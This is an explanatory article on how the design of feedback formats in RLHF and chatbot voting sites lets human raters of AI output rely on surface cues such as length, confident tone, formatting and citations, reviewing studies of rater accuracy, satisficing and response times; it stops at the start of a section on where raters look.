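# How feedback formats invite raters of AI output to take shortcuts

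## What is a rater asked to do, and where can effort be saved?

A rater is anyone who judges the output of an AI system, from a contractor paid to work through a queue of tasks to a user who clicks a thumbs-up. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to train them to produce more of what raters liked. The best-known way to do this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

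Judging well takes time. A long answer about tax law can look authoritative and be wrong, and only someone who looks up the rule will find out. A rater in a hurry can go by surface cues, which are features visible at a glance, such as length, a confident tone, tidy headings and fluent prose. Judging from these cues instead of doing the checking the task requires is a shortcut. How tempting the shortcut is depends partly on the feedback format, the form the judgment must take, such as a choice between two responses, a score or a set of marked passages.

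凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes a worry that had spread by 2025 that chatbots trained on ratings had become very good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. AI companies responded by paying professionals to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. Mercor, a firm that recruits such people, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time workers taking a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. It is easiest to see where raters' effort goes in the older, simpler task of picking the better of two responses.

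### One comparison from start to finish

AI companies seldom publish the instructions they give to raters. One short public set is *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who commissioned human data while at the AI company Hugging Face. Lambert asks the rater to read a prompt and two chatbot responses, then judge which response is more "helpful", which he defines as the one the rater personally finds more useful. The rater answers by moving a slider from 1 (A is much better) to 8 (B is much better). The slider has no midpoint, so a rater who sees a tie must still favor one response slightly with a 4 or a 5.

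Suppose the prompt asks how to store and reheat cooked rice. Response A is 150 words of plain text and includes the advice to chill the rice within an hour or two. Response B is 450 words under neat headings. It covers four ways of reheating, but includes the false claim that rice left on the counter overnight is fine as long as you heat it until it steams. Following that advice could make someone ill, because a bacterium common in rice can leave behind a toxin that reheating does not destroy. The rater moves the slider to 7 and starts the next task.

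Almost every developer reduces an answer like the 7 to a bare pair, one response chosen and one rejected, according to Lambert in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF. A 5 from a hesitant rater then counts the same as an 8 from an emphatic one. The pair goes into the training data for a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the odds that one response wins. The developer then has the chatbot, known in this role as the policy, write responses to many prompts. The reward model scores each response, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards the responses that scored well.

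*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this sequence to build InstructGPT, a model that came shortly before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts. To speed up collection, it had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, then trained on every pair within each ranking. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so a contractor who sorted nine responses by how thorough they looked would have supplied 36 training examples.

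The clicks still carried useful information. On tasks where the response should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for the older GPT-3. But the clicks don't record the rater's reasons. The training data would be the same whether the rater in the rice example missed the sentence about leaving rice out overnight, noticed it but thought the rest of the response made up for it, or read only the headings.

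### The work behind a careful click

To give a sound answer, the rater has to read the prompt closely enough to know what the user needs, read both responses to the end, and find where they differ. Some of the differences will be matters of fact, which the rater has to look up. The rater then has to weigh the differences, deciding, for example, whether one dangerous sentence outweighs 300 words of useful extra advice. The last step is to turn that verdict into a point on the slider.

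The slider position is the only part of this work that the buyer of the rating is sure to see. For unfamiliar topics, Lambert asks for "light research" or lets the rater skip the task, but a 7 looks the same whether or not the rater did the research. He also sensibly asks raters to watch for responses that promise to do the task but don't, drift into an invented conversation, or break off partway, all of which a rater can spot without checking any facts.

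Buyers can look for skipped work by logging the time each task takes, although a rater can leave the page open, or by measuring how often raters agree. The contractors whose rankings Ouyang and colleagues used for training agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which the researchers called quite high for such a complex task. But two raters who both pick the longer response will also agree, so agreement doesn't show that they read the responses carefully. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* makes a similar argument about questionnaires, where quick, good-enough answers can make the data look more consistent than they are.

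Buyers can also mix in golden questions, which are tasks whose right answer they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies these as a way to encourage effort. They catch raters who rely on a surface cue, such as length, only if the buyer chooses them carefully. If the longer response is the right one in most golden questions, a rater who just picks the longer response will pass.

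### The main formats

Other formats ask for other products, and each has its own cheapest answer.

| Format | What the rater must produce | What the rater can produce without reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A choice between two responses, sometimes with a strength | Any choice, including the longer or neater response |
| Absolute rating | A score for one response on a scale | A safe score near the top or the middle |
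| Rubric | A separate score on each item in a list of criteria | One overall impression, copied down the list |
| Span-level annotation | Marks on the particular words or passages that are good or faulty | A blank page, or a mark on whatever stands out |
| Step-level annotation | A verdict on each step of a solution or of an AI agent's run | "Correct" on every step |
| Written reason | A sentence or more explaining the judgment | A stock phrase such as "clear and detailed" |
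| Edit | An improved version of the response | A small change of wording |
| Approval | A yes or no, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | A yes |

Raters can take shortcuts even in more demanding formats. A rater who marks no errors in a passage may have read it carefully and found none, or may not have read it at all, and the result looks the same. The same is true when a rater marks every step of a ten-step proof "correct". Lambert describes marked passages and written critiques as a richer signal that is harder to collect, and says that developers do not often use them extensively.

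### Satisficing

Psychologists and economists use the term satisficing for searching until an option meets an aspiration level, a standard of "good enough", and then stopping without looking for the best option. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955, according to *Satisficing*, a research survey by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022). Economic theory at the time assumed that people worked out the best choice available. Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that some of the limits on a choice lie inside the person making it, including how much that person can compute. In 1956 he asked how simple a creature's way of choosing could be while still accounting for its behavior, and concluded that living things adapt well enough to get by but fall well short of optimizing.

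A rater searches for a verdict that feels defensible and will pass the platform's checks. This standard is the rater's aspiration level, which in Simon's account falls after failure and rises after success. A rater who keeps running out of time may therefore come to settle for less.

In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires. A careful respondent must understand the question, search memory, form a judgment and match it to one of the available answers. Krosnick proposed that when this takes real effort, some people search and judge in a partial or biased way, and others skip both steps. He listed the resulting habits as taking the first answer that seems reasonable, agreeing with whatever statement the question makes, giving much the same score to different things, and saying "don't know". Each has a likely counterpart in AI rating. For example, agreeing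 with the statement resembles approving an agent's action by default, and giving much the same score resembles entering a 4 on every line of a rubric.

According to Krosnick, satisficing becomes more likely as the task gets harder and less likely as the respondent's ability and motivation increase.

Rating is hard when responses are long, subjects are unfamiliar and claims need looking up. Li (2025) notes in *Old Experience Helps* that survey respondents satisfice more when questions are long, complex or late in the survey. Much rating work is all three. Deadlines make it worse, because even a conscientious person with three minutes to check several claims will take shortcuts. In Guardian reporting quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a rater of Google's Gemini models had her timer cut from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read,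 fact-check and rate about 500 words per response and sometimes more. Two years earlier, raters of Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

Ability here means more than general intelligence. The rater has to know the subject or know how to check it quickly, and a specialist can see in seconds what would take an outsider half an hour to work out. Ability also depends on the match between rater and task, which changes with every prompt, so a rater who is quick and reliable on contract law may be unable to judge the answer about rice.

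Motivation covers pay, interest and the belief that somebody will look at the work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* models motivation mathematically by treating effort as a level of commitment that the rater chooses. When a rater writes or edits a response, its quality varies randomly around an average equal to that level. The buyer has to give the rater a reason to choose a high one.

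*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) varied the instructions and pay given to 307 annotators, and found that clear rules and higher pay improved performance. Accuracy averaged 79% but ranged from 41% to 99%. Since 89% of participants said the task was not difficult, their sense of ease was evidently a poor guide to their accuracy.

Support for the role of motivation is less clear in the survey research itself. An early test, also called *Satisficing*, found more satisficing among less cognitively sophisticated respondents, as the theory predicts, but no more among people who cared little about the topic. So caring about a subject may do less to keep a rater reading than the theory suggests.

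Some raters have no opinion to report, even when they try. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people routinely answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that annotation tasks require an answer anyway. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That figure doesn't measure how often raters take shortcuts, since careful people can also be inconsistent on hard questions. The researchers also acknowledge that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other.

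### When a cue is a shortcut

Suppose a developer finds that raters chose the longer response in 65 of 100 comparisons. That number alone isn't enough to conclude that they were taking shortcuts. Length may be a cue that raters use, it may track quality, or raters may rely on it instead of checking the responses. All three can be true in a single batch of ratings.

The 65 choices show only that length and choice are correlated. The longer responses may really have been better. A request for a travel plan often deserves more than two sentences, and a careful reader would choose the fuller answer. In that case length is a valid cue, meaning that it correlates with the quality the rater is supposed to judge. It becomes a shortcut when the rater relies on it instead of reading. Someone who picks B because it fills the screen, without reading the responses, has taken a shortcut even if B is better.

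That last case is the hardest to catch, because the label is correct. Li, who experiments on language models used as annotators, similarly distinguishes accurate annotations from effective ones, because a label can match the expert's and still come from a superficial cue. To tell the difference, a researcher needs cases where the worse response has the cue, like the rice example, where the longer response contains the dangerous mistake. Even there, a rater who picks the wrong response may have read every word and not known about the toxin.

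Whether a rater is taking a shortcut also depends on the task. Under Lambert's instructions, raters report which answer they personally find more useful, so they can legitimately favor one for its clear headings. Choosing by the headings is a shortcut if raters are told to pick the more accurate response.

### A working hypothesis

Researchers found paid online raters skipping the reading fourteen years before the InstructGPT paper. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) used Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks to hire people to rate the quality of Wikipedia articles on a seven-point scale and suggest improvements, for five cents per task. Of 210 suggestions, 102 (48.6%) were useless, such as "None" or the same sentence pasted under every article. Raters finished 64 of the tasks in under a minute. Overall, the raters' scores correlated only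 loosely with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators (r = 0.50).

The researchers then changed the form but kept the pay the same. Before giving a score, raters now had to count the article's references, images and sections, and supply four to six keywords summarizing it. This was meant to make a believable fake answer take as much effort as an honest one. Useless responses fell to 2.5%, the median time rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds, and the correlation with the administrators' scores rose to 0.66.

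The result suggests, as a working hypothesis, that a format for rating AI output resists shortcuts to the extent that raters cannot give an acceptable answer without reading the output.

The experiment is inconclusive. Answering the extra questions takes time, so raters who worked more slowly may not have read more closely. Raters can count references without reading a sentence, so of the added questions, only the one about keywords requires attention to the content. With just 14 articles, the rise in correlation could easily be due to chance. Eight people gave 73% of the suspect answers in the first round, so the new form may have worked partly by deterring a few habitual cheats. Kittur and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that questions with checkable answers lead raters to expect someone to check their work.

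Faking has also become easier since 2008. A chatbot can supply keywords, or a paragraph of plausible reasons, in seconds, so a format that forced people to read in 2008 may now let them paste in an answer without reading. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report about OpenAI's paid trainers under a headline saying that they cheated with AI.

Much therefore depends on what counts as "acceptable". If the hypothesis is right, asking raters to mark errors should help little when the buyer accepts submissions with no errors marked, and a simple choice between two responses could work well if raters first had to answer a question they could only get right by reading both.

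## Which surface cues sway raters, and how do we know?

Researchers can learn what influences raters by searching existing ratings for patterns, such as how often the longer response wins. They can also produce responses that differ in one cue and see whether the ratings change. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did both in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*.

### What one score leaves out

Hosking and colleagues started with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of paid online raters scored each output from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same outputs for ten types of error, answering yes or no for each. These included factual mistakes, misreporting what the prompt said, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request.

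The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each type of error took off the first group's scores. Refusals lowered scores the most. Factual mistakes and misreporting the prompt lowered them much less, so a response could be wrong and still score well. Four of the ten types had no measurable effect, but they were too rare for the researchers to determine whether raters minded them.

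The first group may have cared about mistakes but failed to notice them, which would also explain the low weight. The regression could count only the mistakes that the second group caught. Raters agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), which are easier to spot than an error such as a wrong date.

The researchers also included some outputs written for a different prompt. Raters marked these down more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these outputs, even though moving an output to a different prompt doesn't add either kind of error. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a first impression and then judge the details by it.

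The second group also gave an overall score, besides checking for errors. For almost every type of error, these scores tracked the errors more closely than the first group's. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect, meaning that asking raters about particular errors changes what they count as good. If so, a buyer could get a score that is more sensitive to errors by adding questions. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because one person's score and error marks tend to agree anyway. The second group also earned twice as much per pair of responses, for a longer task.

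### Confident tone

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new outputs and varied their tone with an instruction that raters did not see. In one version they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and in another they told it to sound cautious and uncertain. A third version asked for simple language, a fourth asked for complex language, and a fifth had no such instruction. Because a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a response contains, they checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

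| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to paid raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in assertive text, where the researchers found the most. They reported less than a tenth as many errors as the researchers did in assertive text, compared with more than half as many in cautious text. The pattern was similar for misreporting the prompt, which raters found in 2.6% of assertive responses and the researchers found in 19.3%.

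The cautious instruction changed more than tone. It raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the comparison. The remaining cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Those differences should have led raters to report fewer errors, but raters reported more. The small size of the expert check is a more serious limit. If its 300 examples were split evenly across the five versions, each version had about 60, so the 12.5% represents only a handful of faulty responses. The checkers also knew what they were testing.

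Across the 1,500 outputs, overall quality scores correlated strongly with how assertive the response seemed (r = 0.68). This correlation alone is weak evidence of shortcuts, because raters may reward confidence or good responses may simply seem confident. The table is better evidence because it compares what raters found with what was in the outputs.

### Complex language

Complexity also correlated with quality, at 0.53, but there is no sign that complex language made raters miss more factual errors. Raters reported these errors at about the same rate in simple text (5.1%) and complex text (4.4%), while the researchers found more in the simple text (25.0% against 18.6%). Raters did overlook more repetition when the language was complex.

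Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested jargon more directly. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from data used to train reward models, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then made 100 pairs of responses meant to differ only in jargon. A language model rewrote a response to add technical terms, then rewrote the result to remove them, so that both versions were model rewrites. Three people judged each pair. When a majority had a preference, they chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time.

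The two figures need not conflict. In ordinary data, technical terms often appear because the question is technical and the writer knows the subject. The rewriting model added them where they weren't needed. In one example, it turned a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The experiment shows that people dislike needless jargon when they see it next to a plain version, but it doesn't show that jargon never impresses them.

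### Length

Length is the cue with the most data behind it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared chosen and rejected responses in 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen ones were generally longer. Not all of these preferences came from paid raters. One dataset records Reddit users' preferences among answers written by other people, and in another a reward model supplied the labels.

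Public voting sites give a more precise figure. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate each model's strength from the votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site added length to the formula:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

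LMSYS rescales the length term so that its coefficient, γ, can be compared with those for other features. With headings, lists and bold text also in the formula, γ for length was 0.249. This means that if two models are equally strong, the one whose response is one unit longer on the rescaled measure is favored by about 56 to 44. That edge is modest in any one vote but adds up over thousands. When LMSYS controlled for style, the small model Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

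LMSYS calls this "style control", but acknowledges that length and quality may rise together for reasons the formula leaves out. A response that works through a reasoning problem step by step is longer than one that only states the answer, and often more useful. If voters prefer it for the working, the formula still attributes part of the win to length. In *JudgmentBench (2026)*, a study of how lawyers judge AI output, the longer response was the better one in 99.3% of the original pairs, so the researchers later ran a test with the lengths reversed.

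There is good evidence that much of raters' preference for length is a preference for what the extra words contain. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. The coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for prompts that asked for a simple fact. Voters who merely picked the longer answer would have done so whatever the prompt, so they seem to prefer longer answers mainly when the question requires more detail.

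Hu and colleagues had 25 people who work with language models in the tech industry compare GPT-4's usual responses with versions the model had written to be concise or detailed. The concise versions won 10.8% of the time and the detailed ones 61.6%. When the researchers repeated the comparison against responses of similar length, the concise versions won 29.6% of the time and the detailed ones 56.0%. Matching for length moved both win rates about halfway to 50%. Something other than length must explain the rest, perhaps what a model leaves out when told to give only the most crucial points.

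Longer responses don't always get higher ratings. In the data from Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length until responses became repetitive, then fell. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model lengthen responses while keeping everything else the same, raters preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of the pairs with a clear majority.

The raters in this experiment showed no apparent bias toward length, but they worked under unusual conditions. Each judged at most three pairs, had to write a justification, and knew that the researchers would reject careless work. The texts in each pair were also nearly identical, which made padding easy to spot. A rater comparing two quite different responses on the fortieth task of the day might still treat length as a sign of thoroughness.

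### Formatting and cheerfulness

Formatting seems to matter less than length in the Chatbot Arena data, at least when the analysis controls for length. With that control, LMSYS found coefficients of 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because longer responses tend to contain more lists. A cue's apparent strength therefore depends on which other cues the analysis includes.

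Emojis had almost no effect. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 follow-up from the same voting site, LMArena (now Arena), the coefficient for emojis was −0.004, against 0.238 for length. A friendly or enthusiastic tone helped slightly and a neutral one hurt slightly. Responses that a language model had classed as very positive beat neutral ones 64% of the time, before any adjustment for length or for which model wrote them. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to insult them and are pleased when it does. If that is right, these votes are hardly shortcuts, because the users were judging whether they got what they asked for.

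In more recent votes, formatting was more strongly associated with winning among weak models than among strong ones. *What Wins a Vote? (2026)* analyzes compar:IA, a French voting site, and sorts the models into tiers by rating. Among the weakest models, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 20.3% better odds of winning, and the same increase in lists went with 13.8% better odds. Among the strongest, the same increase in bold text went with 13.5% better odds, but the increase in lists went with 5.4% worse odds. Voters may rely on layout when neither response has much else to offer, or weak models may use lists differently from strong ones. We can't tell from the votes which explanation is right.

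In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, structure was the only cue that people liked more in isolation than in ordinary data. In the 2,500 existing comparisons, a response formatted as a list beat one that wasn't 65.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, people chose the more structured version roughly nine times in ten, about as often as reward models did. So tidy formatting wins votes by itself. That becomes a problem when the list is wrong and the paragraph is right, but this experiment didn't include such cases.

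### Fluency

Fluency is hard to study in current ratings because almost every response is fluent. Even in 2023, only about 1% of the outputs that Hosking and colleagues collected had grammar or spelling mistakes, too few to show an effect on the scores. So researchers have to add mistakes themselves. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd and expert raters compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

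This is close to the situation in the rice example, where a visible strength competes with a hidden fault. It doesn't show how much of one offsets the other, because there is no common scale for wrong facts and misplaced verbs. But it suggests why good prose may be a worse guide to accuracy than it used to be. When weak models wrote clumsily, the clumsiness was a useful warning, but raters get no such warning from a model that writes equally well whether it is right or wrong.

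### Citations

Raters can open a citation to check a claim, or they can treat its mere presence as a surface cue. Miroyan and colleagues found that voters favored responses with more citations (a coefficient of 0.209). They then had a language model compare each cited page with the corresponding claim in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have favored irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

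This preference for irrelevant citations is the most worrying result from the voting sites, because such citations add nothing to the answer that could justify it. Still, Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were on a related subject and may have looked useful to a voter who opened them. A response with many citations, both relevant and irrelevant, may also draw on a wider search.

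Researchers behaved differently as raters on *SciArena (2025)*, a voting site where they compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. They clearly preferred citations that matched the claims, and they cared less about length (coefficient 0.141).

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 comparisons from the same site. They controlled for which models wrote the responses, the type of question, and how much content was unique to each response. After these controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations went with a 3.5-point *lower* chance of winning, while citing a wider spread of sources went with a 1.8-point higher chance. The effect of length was no longer significant.

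In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by raters with PhDs, Hou and colleagues again found that raters preferred fewer but more varied citations. Raters also marked down responses whose citations didn't match the reference list. But here length had a large effect, 21.4 points. The researchers suggest that differences in the raters, the setup and the responses may explain why results differed between the two sets. All the responses in the smaller set came from the same two models, so its length effect may partly reflect a preference for one of them.

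This result therefore conflicts with the earlier one but doesn't directly contradict it. Hou and colleagues studied experts with access to the cited sources, while Miroyan and colleagues studied members of the public asking their own questions. Experts may open the sources or recognize the papers. A direct test would randomly give some raters good citations and others bad ones, and neither study did this.

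Hou and colleagues ran a version of that test on LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human raters. Scrambling the words in the cited titles or changing the publication years lowered preference for a response by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. Swapping the links, so that titles pointed to the wrong pages, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges couldn't open the links, so they could react only to how the references looked. A human rater who doesn't click the links is in much the same position.

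### How to tell a better response from a better-looking one

Adding a cue to a ranking formula, as the voting sites do, can't show whether the cue fooled raters, because the formula's only measure of quality is the votes themselves. *What Wins a Vote?* found that the change in a model's rating after style control correlated almost perfectly with its average use of formatting (r = −0.98). In effect, the adjustment deducted points from models in proportion to how much they formatted. If good models format more because it helps readers, the adjustment penalizes them for helping.

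Hu and colleagues compared responses of equal length, which is better for ranking models because neither response can win by being longer. But this method excludes pairs of unequal length, so it can't show whether a rater who chose the longer response in such a pair chose badly.

Rewriting a response to change only the cue comes closer to showing that the cue sways raters, because any preference must then be due to the rewrite. But changing only the cue is difficult. When Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate lengthening with a sentence about the benefits of exercise, the longer version adds a recommendation to exercise at least 30 minutes a day. Even a perfect rewrite shows only that people like or dislike a cue when the content is equal, not that they would accept worse content to get it.

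To test whether a cue makes raters less accurate, a researcher needs responses that are known to be right or wrong, each in a version with the cue and a version without. If raters catch a mistake in the plain version but miss it in the polished one, the polish has made them less accurate. The tone experiment by Hosking and colleagues approximates this design, although the model wrote new content for each tone.

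*Not Too Short, Not Too Long (2026)* applies a similar design to length. Participants saw correct and incorrect responses from a language model in short, medium and long versions, and decided whether to agree with each. They rejected incorrect responses an estimated 54% of the time at medium length, 31% when long and 25% when short. They may have accepted short mistakes most often because a bare answer gives the reader little to check. If they had simply trusted length, they would have accepted long mistakes most often. However, participants judged one response at a time, so the result doesn't show which of two they would have picked.

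## How closely do raters read?

Votes and scores don't show how closely raters read, so researchers have timed raters, tracked their eyes, and tested whether they recognize the response they picked a moment earlier.

### Swapping the chosen response

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted an experiment from psychology. In the original, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one before asking for reasons. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

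Wu recruited 50 people online and showed each of them 20 pairs of short chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic. Participants picked the better response in each pair. Half the time, a new page then showed the chosen response alone and asked for a written reason. On four of the 20 trials, that page showed the rejected response instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants could not paste in text, and the site did not accept reasons that were too short or repetitive.

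Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four. The reasons they wrote for choices they hadn't made were about as long as their reasons for real choices and took about as long to write. One participant had picked a response that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

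The reasons raters gave are mixed evidence of how closely they read, not proof that 91% of them don't read. Wu had language models sort the reasons by which response each drew on, with manual checks.

| What the written reason drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The response the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response swapped in | 21.0% |
| Neither, only general praise | 35.5% |
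| The participant noticed the swap | 9.0% |

In the first row, participants remembered something specific about the response they had chosen, so they must have read at least part of it. They apparently didn't check the text in front of them when they wrote the reason. In the second row, participants read the text on the page but may have forgotten which response they had picked. Only the reasons in the third row, such as "Good response. I like it", could come from someone who read almost nothing, though a careful reader with little to say could also write them.

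Participants could also have failed to report a swap for reasons other than careless reading. They had just seen both responses, so either one would look familiar. Some pairs may have been very similar, because Wu excluded only those in which the two texts were almost identical. Nine participants did not object to any swap during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. To separate poor reading from poor memory, an experiment would need a comparison group who had certainly read both responses. If that group missed the swaps just as often, the test would be measuring memory.

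The choices participants made before any swap matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the labels are a poor standard for comparison, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own annotators only about 63% of the time. Many of these pairs are probably so close that two careful readers could easily disagree.

The swap came after raters clicked, so it would not have changed any training data. Wu did separately train reward models on deliberately swapped labels. For buyers of ratings, the more immediate lesson is that a fluent, specific reason is weak evidence that the rater held that view when choosing.

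### Asking the same rater twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which one person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help.

Skimming can't explain that case, because a greeting has so little text. The rater probably had no opinion about it but had to enter a number anyway. Another case looks more like inattention. A chatbot merely repeated the user's prompt, and the same rater scored the response 1 one time and 47 another. The researchers attributed only 4 of the 44 cases to confusion or careless reading, and 25 to the rater having no real opinion. They inferred these causes from the scores and the content, because nobody had watched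 the raters.

Their finding that removing the most inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts comes from a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so their errors did not cancel out, and including them made the prompts look safer.

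Careless answering could produce this pattern. Random scores average around 50, which would pull down the average for any prompt that deserves a higher score. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and the type of content. That is a fair argument against blaming carelessness for the whole pattern, but raters can pass attention checks without reading closely. In the experiments by Hosking and colleagues, raters nearly always marked down responses to the wrong prompt but still missed most of the factual errors in assertive text.

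Removing inconsistent raters also misses some shortcuts, since someone who enters 95 for every prompt never contradicts themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce a better reward model.

Stress might also shift judgments. According to one proposal, working for long periods in distressing conditions changes which responses raters prefer. Colleagues in the same conditions would drift the same way, so averaging their votes would not remove the drift. There is a plan for testing this hypothesis, but no data from raters supports it yet.

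### What a fast answer means

Some raters answer too quickly to have read everything. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters each compared 60 pairs of roughly 450-word stories on six dimensions. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, but one rater's median was 108 seconds. Reading both stories in that time would require 500 words a minute, about twice the usual adult pace, and leave no time for scoring. The researchers defend this rater's work because the pace stayed steady and leaving the rater out changed the results no more than leaving out some of the slower ones. A steady pace is evidence against growing fatigue but not against skimming, since someone who skims every story also keeps a steady pace.

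Skimming isn't always a shortcut. *Hear Me Out* (2023) cites an experiment in which people judged whether documents were relevant to a search. They took about 10 seconds for 100 words and about 25 seconds for 1,000. That is too little time to read 1,000 words, but a person can often tell from a few lines that a document is on topic. Checking the facts in it would take far longer.

Most answers are neither impossibly fast nor obviously slow, and these are harder to interpret. Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold. In this model, the same short response time can occur because one response is clearly better and the evidence builds quickly, or because the rater is satisficing and has set a low threshold.

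*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method for reward models that can treat a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference. The method ranks each rater's comparisons separately from fastest to slowest, because some people are quicker than others, and trains the reward model to put a bigger gap between the two scores when the rater answered quickly. On artificial data, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the comparisons. But the researchers had simulated the response times so that clearer differences tended to produce faster answers, and they didn't simulate any raters who skipped the reading.

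The advantage disappeared when the researchers tried the method on real data from MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 crowd workers. Response time was not a useful signal there. They suspect that the extra questions in that task, about the strength of the preference and the reasons for it, lengthened the response times and hid the pattern. Fast responses from raters who skipped the reading, mixed in with fast responses to easy decisions, could also have hidden it. Using a different signal, how much four raters agreed on a comparison, raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 points.

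The method could do harm if a developer used it on hurried raters. In the rice example, a rater who glanced at the headings and chose the dangerous answer within five seconds would count as strongly preferring it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) makes a theoretical case for logging response times, which standard preference datasets don't yet do. Its mathematical model gives all raters the same evidence threshold, so it doesn't account for a rater who settles for less evidence than others.

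Slow answers do not guarantee quality either. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) examined crowd workers who matched names in a text to database entries. Workers who spent longer were more accurate on some items, less accurate on others, and no different on the rest. A minimum time per task will catch the most blatant skipping, but raising it further may not improve judgments.

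### Where raters look

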